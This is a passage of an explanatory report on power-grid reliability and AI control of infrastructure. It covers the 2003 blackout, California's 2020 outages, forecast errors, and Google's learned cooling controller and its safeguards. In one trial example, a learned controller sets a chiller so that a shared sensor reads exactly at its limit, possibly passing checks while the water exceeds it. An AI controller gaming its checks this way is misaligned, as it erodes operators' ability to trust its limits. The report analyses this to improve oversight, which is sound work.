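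Contingency analysis starts from the estimate of the grid's current state and simulates the loss of each line or power station separately. Operators try to keep the grid able to survive any single loss, a rule known as N-1. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 500 MW, bring 900 MW into a city. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, which is safe. But if another then fails, the last line has to carry 900 MW. After the first failure, no line is overloaded and no limit alarm sounds, so only the simulation shows operators that they need to act quickly.

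Other functions look ahead. Large power stations can take hours to start, so operators or an electricity market must decide the day before which ones will run. This is known as unit commitment. An optimiser looks for the cheapest set of power stations that satisfies

available capacity ≥ forecast demand + reserve

The reserve is spare capacity kept in case a power station fails or the demand forecast is too low. If demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve, operators can try to import power or ask customers to use less. If that isn't enough, they have to cut some customers off to protect the rest of the grid.

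### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, and interrupted 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The 2003 power cut began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, responsible for monitoring the grid across several utilities. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), had a different coordinator, PJM.

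| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops producing reliable results |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit in northern Ohio, shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | The main server running FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy's Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and fails |
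| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line touches a tree and fails |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line, after several contacts with a tree, fails for good |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the IT staff that the computers are not updating |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are back in full automatic operation |
| 16:06 | The overloaded Sammis-Star line fails, and the blackout spreads beyond control |

The three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 were within their emergency limits, and the first was at 44% of its limit. They failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna-Juniper failed, the load on Star-South Canton rose from an estimated 82% to 120% of its normal rating.

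After the third failure, smaller lines also began to fail. The loss of the Sammis-Star line then cut the high-voltage route into northern Ohio from the east. Power shifted to lines in neighbouring areas, and automatic protection disconnected lines and generators one after another to prevent damage.

### A state estimator left switched off

MISO's trouble started when the estimator's model showed a line in another utility's network as working although it was out of service. An analyst found the error and had a good estimate by 13:00. While working on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

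MISO discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had failed, and the model again had the wrong status for it. At 15:09 an operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the estimator work on that assumption, until the operator phoned PJM to check. MISO completed its next contingency analysis at 15:41, just as FirstEnergy lost its third line.

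The task force found that the failure of the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's network. It mattered only because it disabled MISO's state estimator, which MISO could have used to warn FirstEnergy. With the estimator working, MISO could have seen from 15:05 that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would overload another line.

MISO received a signal when the Harding-Chamberlin line failed, but its screens showed a change in some switches instead of a failed line. Operators had to look up which line the switches belonged to, and they missed the failure. At the time, MISO still considered its estimator and contingency analysis to be under development.

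### The alarms that stopped without warning

FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for it. When the main server failed, the system moved all its programs to the backup, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

Both servers automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main one at 15:08. Diagnostic checks showed that every program was running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. However, the alarm program was running but still frozen. The IT staff had not told the operators about the failures and did not ask them whether alarms were arriving again.

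Much of the rest of the system still worked, collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP, so both organizations had correct data about FirstEnergy's grid while its own operators thought all was well. The operators could have found the failed lines by checking each screen, but they had no reason to do so as long as they trusted the alarms. For part of the afternoon, the screens also took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts on the wall kept moving, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading.

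At 14:32, AEP, a neighbouring company, called FirstEnergy to ask about a brief interruption on Star-South Canton, a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and did not investigate. AEP called again at 15:19 and got the same answer. Because FirstEnergy had no alarm, AEP then dismissed part of its own correct record as a "fluke", even though a technician had confirmed the interruption on site.

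This is a form of automation bias in which people trusted the absence of alarms. NERC, the organisation that sets North American reliability standards, holds the operators partly responsible in its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). The report notes that they did not suspect the alarm software for more than 90 minutes, although no new alarms arrived in that time.

The less often alarms normally arrived, the less suspicious their absence would have seemed. If alarms came at random, on average one every ten minutes, the probability of none for t minutes would be e^(−t/10). Half an hour without an alarm would have a probability of about 5%, so it would be fairly common. The 88 minutes from 14:14 to 15:42 would have a probability of about 0.015%, or one in 6,600. Operators could in principle have inferred the failure from the lack of alarms, but the probability would have taken 46 minutes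 to fall to 1%. By then Eastlake 5 had long been offline and the first line was about to fail. A test signal sent every minute would have revealed the failure almost at once.

A bug in General Electric's XA/21 energy management system caused the alarm failure. According to The Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, General Electric and a contractor searched millions of lines of code and data for weeks before finding it. A FirstEnergy spokesman said the bug had never appeared before, but the company told the task force that the alarm software had previously failed in other ways. FirstEnergy therefore had reason to plan for a loss of alarms, even though it could not have known about this bug. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that FirstEnergy later applied General Electric's fix and sped up plans to replace the system.

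### Could working software have prevented it?

FirstEnergy had roughly 40 minutes to act after the first line failed at 15:05. The NERC rules of the time gave it 30 minutes to return the grid to a state that could survive another loss. By about 15:46, the only way to avert the blackout was to cut at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that might have come too late. Those 1,500 MW were about 2.4% of the demand that the blackout eventually interrupted.

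With working alarms, the operators would have known about the failed lines, but perhaps not what to do about them. FirstEnergy did not routinely simulate possible failures and ran no such analysis after it lost Eastlake 5. Its operators had learned on the job and had no simulator training for emergencies. The control room lacked a map board showing the main lines, and staff kept separate handwritten logs.

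The task force named four groups of causes: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of what was happening, untrimmed trees, and inadequate support from the reliability coordinators. Trimming the trees would have prevented that afternoon's line failures without better software, but trees touch power lines every summer, and a grid should survive it. MISO was supposed to provide a second check on FirstEnergy, but for most of the afternoon neither organisation had the tools to see the danger.

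### The rule that operators must know when alarms fail

The task force's main recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. NERC now writes mandatory standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves for the United States. One of them, TOP-010, *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, deals with several of the problems seen in 2003. It applies to companies that operate transmission networks or balance supply and demand. Reliability coordinators such as MISO have similar duties under a companion standard.

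| Problem in 2003 | What the standards now require |
|---|---|
| Alarm software froze and operators did not know | A monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails |
| Charts showed old readings as if they were current | Criteria for the quality of data, and a way to show that quality to operators |
| A state estimator had the wrong status for a line | Criteria for the quality of analysis, and steps to correct problems |

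In 2003, FirstEnergy's servers alerted the IT staff but not the grid operators. The rule requires the alert to go to the operators.

A program that monitors alarm software must keep working when that software fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives the example of a "heartbeat" or "watchdog" program, which checks for a regular signal and raises an alert when the signal stops. An earlier draft required the monitor to be independent. NERC dropped the word "independent" for clarity, so the monitor can be part of the same larger system as long as a stalled alarm processor can't disable it.

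A watchdog program can still miss a failure if it checks the wrong thing. One at FirstEnergy that checked only whether the alarm program was running would have reported no fault at 15:08, as the diagnostic checks did. A better watchdog would feed in a harmless test event every minute and check that an alarm appears on the operators' screens. The standard lets companies decide what their watchdogs check.

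NERC gave the data-quality requirements a "medium" risk rating because it thought that breaking them was unlikely to cause cascading failures. In its *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016), FERC disagreed, partly because of the 2003 blackout, and ordered NERC to raise the rating to "high". The alarm requirement kept its medium rating. This seems too low, since the task force counted FirstEnergy's computer failures among the most important causes of the blackout.

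The standards took effect on 1 April 2018, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, almost 15 years after the blackout. By then a second large outage, in Arizona and Southern California in 2011, had led to another recommendation that operators make sure their real-time tools work.

Other organisations with embedded components could use the same kind of monitor. If Bank of America had counted new freezes each day, it would have discovered within a week the fault that stopped it from freezing flagged accounts. A hospital could check whether an alert that normally fires 20 times a day has stopped.

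### California's outages in August 2020

On 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ordered rotating outages, in which utilities cut off one group of customers after another, each for a limited time. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, CAISO's operators knew they had a problem and disconnected customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

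At the governor's request, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) and two state agencies, the California Energy Commission (CEC) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), investigated the 2020 power cuts. Their *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) describes their roles. The CEC prepares long-term forecasts of hourly demand. The CPUC uses a demand forecast to set how much capacity the electricity suppliers it oversees must secure. CAISO runs the transmission grid and the wholesale market.

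Troutman Energy Report's *CAISO, CEC, and CPUC Conclude Several Factors Caused Mid-August Outages in California* (2020) lists three causes that the investigators found: extreme heat, a shortfall in planning, and certain practices in the day-ahead market. CPUC (2021) announced the final analysis in January 2021, and the chair of the Energy Commission said in the joint press release from CAISO that the analysis confirmed the initial findings.

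The heat raised demand in California and neighbouring states at the same time. California normally imports power, but in a heat wave this large its neighbours need more of their own.

According to CPUC (2020), capacity planning targets had not kept pace with the extreme weather that climate change brings. These targets are usually a forecast of peak demand plus a safety margin. If planners base the forecast on past summers while summers are getting hotter, the forecast drifts out of date over years rather than weeks, and the extra demand uses up part of the margin before anything fails.

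Sioshansi (2021), in *California's Outages Blamed On Warming Climate*, thinks the agencies put too much emphasis on the weather. He agrees that heat played a role but blames the "duck curve", the daily shape of the demand that remains after subtracting solar power. It dips at midday and climbs steeply towards evening. Suppose demand is 40,000 MW at 18:00 and solar plants supply 6,000 MW, so other sources must supply 34,000 MW. By 19:30 demand has fallen to 39,000 MW, but solar output has fallen to 500 MW, so other sources must now supply 38,500 MW, which is 4,500 MW more than at 18:00.

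The two explanations are compatible, because a hot evening is worse when solar power is fading, and a plan that has enough capacity for the afternoon peak may not have enough for the hours after it. But they imply different remedies. If heat was the main problem, planners need a larger margin at every hour, whereas under Sioshansi's explanation they mainly need more power in the evening, for example from batteries.

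### Demand that suppliers did not schedule

The day-ahead market made the August 2020 shortage worse because suppliers scheduled too little electricity. Each supplier schedules the amount it expects its customers to use the next day, and the market matches this demand with power stations.

Suppose that power stations can deliver 43,500 MW and demand will be 43,000 MW, but suppliers schedule only 40,000 MW. The market then appears to have 3,500 MW to spare and may sell 2,500 MW of it to other states. The next evening, California has only 41,000 MW left, which is 2,000 MW short. Without the sales, it could have met demand, with only 500 MW in reserve.

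The grid operator can compare the schedules with its own forecast and order more power stations to run. This works if idle capacity is available, but in a heat wave there may be none. According to the CPUC, the market practices did not work as intended under stressed conditions.

Suppliers' forecasts also depend on how recent their data are. Many Californians buy electricity from a local public body or an independent company, while a large utility owns the wires and meters. The final analysis recommended that the utilities share customers' usage data more often so that these suppliers could schedule demand more accurately. UCAN, a consumer group, had already argued in testimony that late smart-meter data were making short-term forecasts worse. It was a party to the proceeding and wanted easier access to the data, but the official recommendation supports its point. A better forecasting model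 would not have helped much if its latest customer data were weeks old.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Forecasters often report their average error, usually as a percentage of demand. This says little about whether the lights will stay on.

Suppose demand is 40,000 MW and the operator keeps 2,000 MW in reserve. If the demand forecast has an average error of 2%, it is typically off by 800 MW, which the reserve covers. But if the forecast is 6% too low on a hot day, the error is 2,400 MW. This exceeds the reserve by 400 MW, and the operator may have to cut off power to some customers.

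A forecast can become more accurate on average but also more dangerous. Forecast A is wrong by 2% every day of the year, which never exhausts the reserve. Forecast B is wrong by 1.5% on 355 days and by 6% on the ten hottest. Its average error is lower, at about 1.6%, but if it is too low on all ten of those days, the shortfall exceeds the reserve each time.

Real forecast errors vary from day to day. If they follow a bell curve around zero and their average size is 2%, their standard deviation is about 2.5%, or 1,000 MW. Demand will then exceed the forecast by more than 2,000 MW on about 2.3% of days, or eight days a year. This estimate may be too optimistic, because large errors tend to be more common than a bell curve predicts, and they cluster in unusual weather.

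If the operator has to keep 1,200 MW of the reserve for the sudden loss of a large power station, only 800 MW remains for forecast errors. In the same example, demand would exceed the forecast by more than 800 MW on about one day in five.

The direction of a forecast error also matters. A forecast that is too high wastes money because power stations run unnecessarily, while one that is too low can lead to outages. As with fraud scores, the two kinds of error have different consequences, but an average of absolute errors counts them equally. A better safety measure is how often demand exceeds the forecast by more than the available reserve, with separate figures for hot evenings and other difficult conditions. The largest such error in recent years is also useful.

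Operators can hold a larger reserve on days when the forecast is uncertain. Keeping 3,000 MW ready every day would cover the 6% error but be expensive on 350 mild days. If the forecast gave a range as well as a single number, the operator could buy the extra 1,000 MW only when the range was wide.

### When everyone uses the same forecast

Independent errors partly cancel when added together. Suppose ten suppliers each serve 4,000 MW of demand, and each supplier's forecast error has a standard deviation of 4%, or 160 MW. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is 160 × √10, or about 506 MW. If all ten suppliers buy the same forecast, their errors are identical in direction and percentage, and the standard deviation of the total is 10 × 160 = 1,600 MW.

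In between, with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two suppliers, the standard deviation of the total is

σ_total = σ √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this gives about 1,190 MW, so even partly shared errors remove most of the benefit of having ten forecasts. If errors are normally distributed, the combined error would exceed a 2,000 MW reserve about once in 70 years with independent forecasts, but on about one day in ten with a shared forecast.

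This means a change that helps each supplier can harm the grid. Suppose all ten suppliers buy a new product that reduces each one's error from 4% to 3%. Each supplier is now more accurate, but if their earlier errors were independent, the standard deviation of their total error rises from 506 MW to 1,200 MW.

Demand forecasts from different vendors are rarely independent, because most depend on a weather forecast, and many companies may get theirs from the same few weather models. If such a model puts tomorrow's temperature three degrees too low, the vendors' demand forecasts will all be too low. The same error may also affect forecasts for the neighbouring states from which the operator hopes to import power. California's planning has a similar weakness. If a long-term demand forecast is too low, requirements based on it will leave many suppliers short at once, even if each one meets its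 obligation in full.

Using several forecasts with different methods and weather data reduces the risk. If forecasts that normally agree suddenly differ by 2,000 MW, operators have good reason to hold more reserve. Agreement is weaker evidence of safety, since all the forecasts may have the same flaw.

### Machine learning in forecasts and control rooms

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*, demand forecasting was one of the earliest uses of machine learning in power systems, starting with neural networks that predicted demand over short periods. Such a model learns from past days how demand varies with things such as temperature, hour, day of the week and recent consumption. Solar forecasts work in much the same way, and their inputs include cloud cover and the position of the sun.

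Grid operators are now considering more uses of AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, lists applications in operations and planning. ERCOT expects machine learning to make forecasts more accurate and to give control-room staff real-time recommendations so they can decide faster in critical moments, and it considers the techniques already proven. PJM (2024), reporting on its own experiments, is more cautious. It sees enormous potential but does not expect to realise all of it overnight, and it sets out five needs an operator must meet to deploy AI successfully and keep it working.

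Learned forecasts are likely to be most accurate on ordinary days, because their training data includes thousands of them, and less accurate in record heat. A model built from decision trees predicts by averaging past cases that resemble tomorrow. If the highest demand in its training data was 45,000 MW, it will hardly ever predict 48,000 MW, however hot the day. A neural network can predict values beyond its past data, but nobody can be sure that it has learned the right relationship there. Older hot days also become a poorer guide as demand patterns drift, for example when more people install air conditioning.

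To compare the forecasts fairly, the operator would therefore run the new one beside the old one without acting on it, much as Amsterdam could have scored applications in the background, and count the days on which each was too low by more than the reserve. One year is not enough. Suppose that in a year the old forecast fails on eight days and the new one on four others. If both were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur by chance about 19% of the time. Over three years at the same rates, the old forecast would fail 24 times and the new one 12, and that probability would drop to about 3%.

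The operator can shorten the wait by testing both forecasts on past summers. The tests have to use the weather forecasts available at the time, not the temperatures measured later. Otherwise they leave out one of the largest sources of error and make both forecasts look safer than they are.

When MISO's state estimator had the wrong status for a line, it produced a large mismatch, and engineers knew they couldn't trust the result. A neural network making recommendations in the control room would usually return a plausible number for any input, including one with a missing line or a frozen meter. It could therefore fail without operators noticing, as FirstEnergy's alarms did.

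TOP-010 already requires transmission operators to set criteria for the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments and to show their control-room staff how good it is. NERC's examples are traditional tools such as state estimation, but the wording isn't limited to them, so it seems to cover a learned model used for the same purpose. An operator could, for instance, have the model quickly pick out the most dangerous of thousands of possible failures, then check those with an ordinary simulation to catch false warnings. To find dangerous failures the model missed, the operator would also have to simulate a random sample of those it rated as harmless.

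When the alarms failed in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators could still have checked their screens by hand and phoned neighbouring grid operators for readings, but they had never practised running the grid without alarms. If a control room comes to depend on automatic recommendations, its operators will also need regular practice working without them.

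## Automatic control of data-centre cooling

Since 2018, a machine-learned model has directly adjusted the cooling equipment at several Google data centres, whereas most grid software only advises operators. The model's mistakes can therefore affect the equipment before anyone has checked them.

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a cooling plant carries away. Pumps circulate water, chillers cool it much as a refrigerator would, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Running the towers harder uses more electricity, but it supplies colder water to the chillers, which then use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the load and which machines are running, and engineers can't write a rule for every combination.

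### From advice to direct control

Google began applying machine learning to its data centres in 2014. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past sensor data such as temperatures, power and pump speeds. The networks recommended settings, and data-centre managers decided whether to apply them.

Operators found that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and asked whether it could act by itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the system was now controlling cooling at multiple data centres under the operators' supervision. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported the change the same day.

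Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind then worked with Trane, a provider of building management systems, to adapt the method for other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at two facilities, neither of which was a data centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies which saving was achieved at which site.

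These are all historical results:

| Published | Site | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A Google data centre | The same site with the recommendations switched off | 40% of cooling energy |
| 2018 | Several Google data centres | The sites' performance before automatic control | About 30% of the energy per unit of cooling |
| 2022 | Chiller plant of a university campus | Trane's rule-based controller | 9% of the plant's energy |
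| 2022 | Building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic | Trane's rule-based controller | 13% of the plant's energy |

The 40% reduction applies only to cooling. Evans and Gao put the reduction in the site's total overhead, meaning everything the building uses beyond the computing equipment, at 15%. Suppose the servers draw 10 MW and the whole building draws 11.2 MW. The ratio of the two, 1.12, is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), and the overhead is 1.2 MW. Cutting that overhead by 15% saves 0.18 MW, which is only 1.6% of the building's electricity but still almost 1,600 MWh over a year.

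Evans and Gao's published evidence is a chart of one typical test day. The PUE drops when staff switch the recommendations on and rises again when they switch them off, so the system clearly had an effect, but one day is weak evidence of how well it works over a whole year. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the claim drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

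The 2018 figure covers more sites and a longer period. The improvement grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. But a comparison with past performance also reflects any other changes, such as a milder winter or a repaired chiller. The 40% and 30% figures have different baselines, so the lower figure doesn't mean that direct control worked less well than advice. Google had also restricted the automatic system to a narrower range of settings.

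Luo and colleagues used a much better design. The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The team discarded the first two hours after every switch, when the previous controller still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

Skipping that last step can exaggerate the saving. Suppose a plant uses 300 kW in mild hours and 600 kW in hot hours under the rules, and 270 kW and 570 kW under the learned controller. If 70% of the learned controller's hours are mild but only 50% of the rules' hours are, their averages are 360 kW and 450 kW, an apparent saving of 20%. The true saving is 10% in mild hours and 5% in hot hours.

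Trane's engineers had tuned the rules before the trials, so the savings might be larger compared with an average plant. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the learned controller saved less in hot weather and at high loads, so a building in a hot climate could save less than 9% over a year.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Data centres increasingly use machine learning to control cooling, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026). Reported savings are often above 10%, but the figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what an operator would save at its own site. Google's 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

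*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that Zhan and colleagues (2025) more recently measured savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre. Their controller learned from stored records instead of by trial and error on the running plant.

The heat has also become harder to manage. Luo and colleagues described cooling demand in Google's data centres as relatively stable, but training a large AI model can now take thousands of processors from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes would also be too slow.

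Phaidra (2026), which sells cooling software, says that its learned controller limits temperature overshoots by monitoring the electricity going into the servers. In tests on live systems at NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave, it made overshoots 75% to 80% smaller than well-tuned conventional control did. CoreWeave is now extending it to the rest of its liquid-cooled data centres. These are the vendor's own claims. Smaller overshoots would let operators run the water warmer and save energy, but Phaidra gives no figure for that saving.

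*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review from September, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. Researchers also tend to report how accurately a model predicts without measuring how much energy the predictions save. Alternating between controllers for a full year at several data centres would provide much better evidence than another comparison with past performance.

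### The control loop

Every five minutes, Google's cloud-based controller collects readings from thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. It rules out actions that would break a limit, picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, and sends it to the data centre. The local control system there checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

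Luo and colleagues describe a closely related controller in more detail. At one facility it chose 12 settings, such as the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Most were setpoints, which are targets that conventional controllers in the equipment then worked to reach. In each cycle the software considered up to 100,000 combinations. Ten neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use and how it would affect measurements that had to stay within limits.

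The ten networks give slightly different answers, so every prediction has an average μ and a standard deviation σ. For a measurement with an upper limit u, the software keeps a combination only if

μ_measurement + σ_measurement ≤ u

Among the combinations that remain, it normally picks the one with the lowest value of

μ_energy + σ_energy

Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.0 °C:

| Option | Predicted power | Predicted water temperature | Outcome |
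|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 30 kW | 6.5 ± 0.2 °C | Allowed, scores 430 |
| B | 410 ± 5 kW | 6.6 ± 0.1 °C | Allowed, scores 415 |
| C | 380 ± 10 kW | 6.8 ± 0.4 °C | Rejected, because 6.8 + 0.4 = 7.2 |

The software usually picks B, although A has the lower average prediction. About 5% of the time, it explores by subtracting the uncertainty from each prediction. A then scores 370 and B scores 405, so the software is more likely to choose A. If A turns out well, the networks learn something they could not have learned from B. Option C remains excluded.

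Experts disagree about what to call this kind of control. Luo and colleagues call it reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and recording the results, and they say that Google's data-centre algorithm is similar. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could be predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the plant. The two categories overlap, and Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, apply both terms to a Google system that regulates temperature and airflow on a server floor. Either way, the safeguards have to deal with the risk that a wrong prediction leads to a wrong action.

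### Learning what an action does

A model can predict energy use accurately and still be useless for control. Luo and colleagues first trained theirs on months of records from when Trane's rules controlled the cooling, and those rules had left many settings unchanged. The model learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and the load, and often made no use of the settings. Its average error was low, but such a model predicts the same energy use for a good setting as for a bad one.

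The team discovered this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's prediction with what engineers knew about the plant. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the load is low, but less when it is high. A model that predicted no difference failed the test. Passing these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model, even when its average error was somewhat higher than the old model's.

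The team eventually trained the model only on data from days when the learned controller had run the plant, to teach it the effects of its actions. Days when the rules ran the plant had produced about ten times as much data, but it varied too little. A fraud model benefits for the same reason when a bank approves a random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline.

Learning was harder because the equipment and sensors changed over time. Chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and minerals build up, then recover suddenly after cleaning. Temperature sensors slowly become less accurate until someone recalibrates them. The team therefore retrained the model every day.

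### What each safeguard catches and misses

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, several of which work together. Each of them catches certain faults and misses others.

Operating limits rule out settings that save energy by cooling too little. A chiller uses the least energy when it is off, for example, but a limit on the water temperature prevents the system from leaving it off. Limits can't cover a danger that nobody wrote down, however. The building managers in Luo's trials could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they found it hard to list every such situation in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements. One rule kept chillers from switching on and off too often, but it would not protect a pump from the same kind of wear.

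Uncertainty estimates detect unfamiliar conditions. On a day hotter than any in the training data, the ten networks are likely to disagree, and the controller then avoids the actions they disagree about most. The estimate misses any error that all ten networks share. If a flow meter read 10% too low throughout the training period, all ten learned from the wrong readings and may agree closely on a wrong prediction. Ten electricity suppliers that buy the same demand forecast similarly share any errors in it.

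Two layers of checking protect against faults in the software or the connection. If a bug in the cloud software produces a forbidden setting, the local system can still reject it. Suppose each layer misses 1% of dangerous instructions. If their misses are independent, one dangerous instruction in 10,000 gets past both. But if half of each layer's misses come from a faulty sensor that both use, about one in 200 does.

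The trials show how this could happen. In one plant, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F (about 7 °C). The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, so the main sensor read exactly 45 °F and the plant saved energy. Luo and colleagues present this as a correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which is true if the main sensor is accurate. But if the main sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is at 47 °F. The setting would still pass two layers that both use the main sensor, while a simple rule that set the chiller to 45 °F would have kept the water within the limit.

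If the learned controller fails visibly, the cooling system returns to conventional control. In Luo's trials this happened automatically if a measurement exceeded its limit by too much or if conflicting limits left no permitted action, and only a person could switch the learned controller back on. Google's system also monitors the connection to the cloud, and it changes over gradually so that the equipment doesn't jump from one setting to another.

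The fallback doesn't help with a fault that conventional control can't handle either, such as a broken chiller on the hottest day of the year. It also misses slow problems that never cross a limit, such as a controller that wastes 5% of the plant's energy for months. The rules can become outdated too. Trane's engineers tuned them just before the trials, but an operator who has relied on learned control for five years may have rules that nobody has tested on the current equipment.

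Operators can override the controller at any time, which helps when they know about something that no sensor measures. A technician might hear a pump grinding, or know that a colleague is about to open a valve. But a five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, and nobody will check them all. Automation bias also becomes more likely after months without trouble. If the operator's screen shows the faulty reading of 45 °F, she has no reason to step in.

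An independent sensor would catch several of the faults these safeguards miss, as long as neither the learned controller nor the checks on it use that sensor for anything else.

### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a valve that must close when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic systems of this kind, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with higher levels requiring more reliable protective functions. A function that rarely has to act must fail in fewer than one in 10 of the times it is needed to meet SIL 1, fewer than one in 100 for SIL 2, and fewer than one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

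Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, report that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. AI can make it harder to show that software meets its specification, has no built-in design faults, is simple enough to understand, behaves predictably and can be properly tested. Engineers can check a conventional cut-off program line by line against the requirement "start all chillers at 32 °C". They cannot check a neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

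Testing alone can't easily fill the gap. If a component passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 300 successful tests for SIL 2 and 30,000 for SIL 4, and the tests would have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare and varied. If engineers retrain a model every day, as in Luo's trials, it is also no longer exactly the model they tested the day before.

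Sovrano and Masetti argue that such strictness has kept critical infrastructure from using AI that could save energy. Standards for railways, machinery and the process industry are similarly strict.

A more recent approach lets a learned controller run equipment but does not rely on that controller for safety. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, report that the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers the use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. In a data centre, such a function could be a thermostat with its own sensor and wiring that starts every chiller when the temperature reaches 32 °C, whatever the learned controller has chosen.

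Suppose the learned controller would let the servers overheat once a year, and the thermostat fails in one in 100 such cases. The servers then overheat about once a century, even though nobody has proved anything about the controller's neural network. If the controller would let them overheat once a month, they overheat about once every eight years. The operator therefore has to count how often the thermostat steps in and treat a rising number as a warning, even if no harm has occurred.

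The method works well when there is a simple safe action. In a data centre, that is usually maximum cooling, which does little harm beyond using more electricity. A grid operator often has no equally harmless option, since cutting off customers also does damage.

A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a more formal successor, the technical specification TS 22440. A related specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), covers how people can observe an AI system, take control of it and verify that the handover works. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor and interrupt the system and take over in time. They would let a system run steady operations by itself under human supervision, as Google has done since 2018, but require human approval for decisions with serious consequences.

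None of this decides whether a cooling controller is a "safety component" under the EU AI Act, which has its own definition.

### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) takes its short name here from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which wrote it with Australian, British, Canadian, Dutch, German, New Zealand and other US agencies. It covers mainly machine learning, large language models and AI agents, and has four principles:

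- Understand AI, including its risks and the training that staff need.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, and whether an established technology would do.
- Set up governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and tests away from the live plant first.
- Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies advise operators to make sure that every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. They recommend deciding in advance how poor the AI's output has to be to trigger that switch, and updating emergency procedures to cover the new ways the system can fail and how to bypass the AI. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. They suggest training staff to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, which could expose a faulty reading like the one in the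 cooling example.

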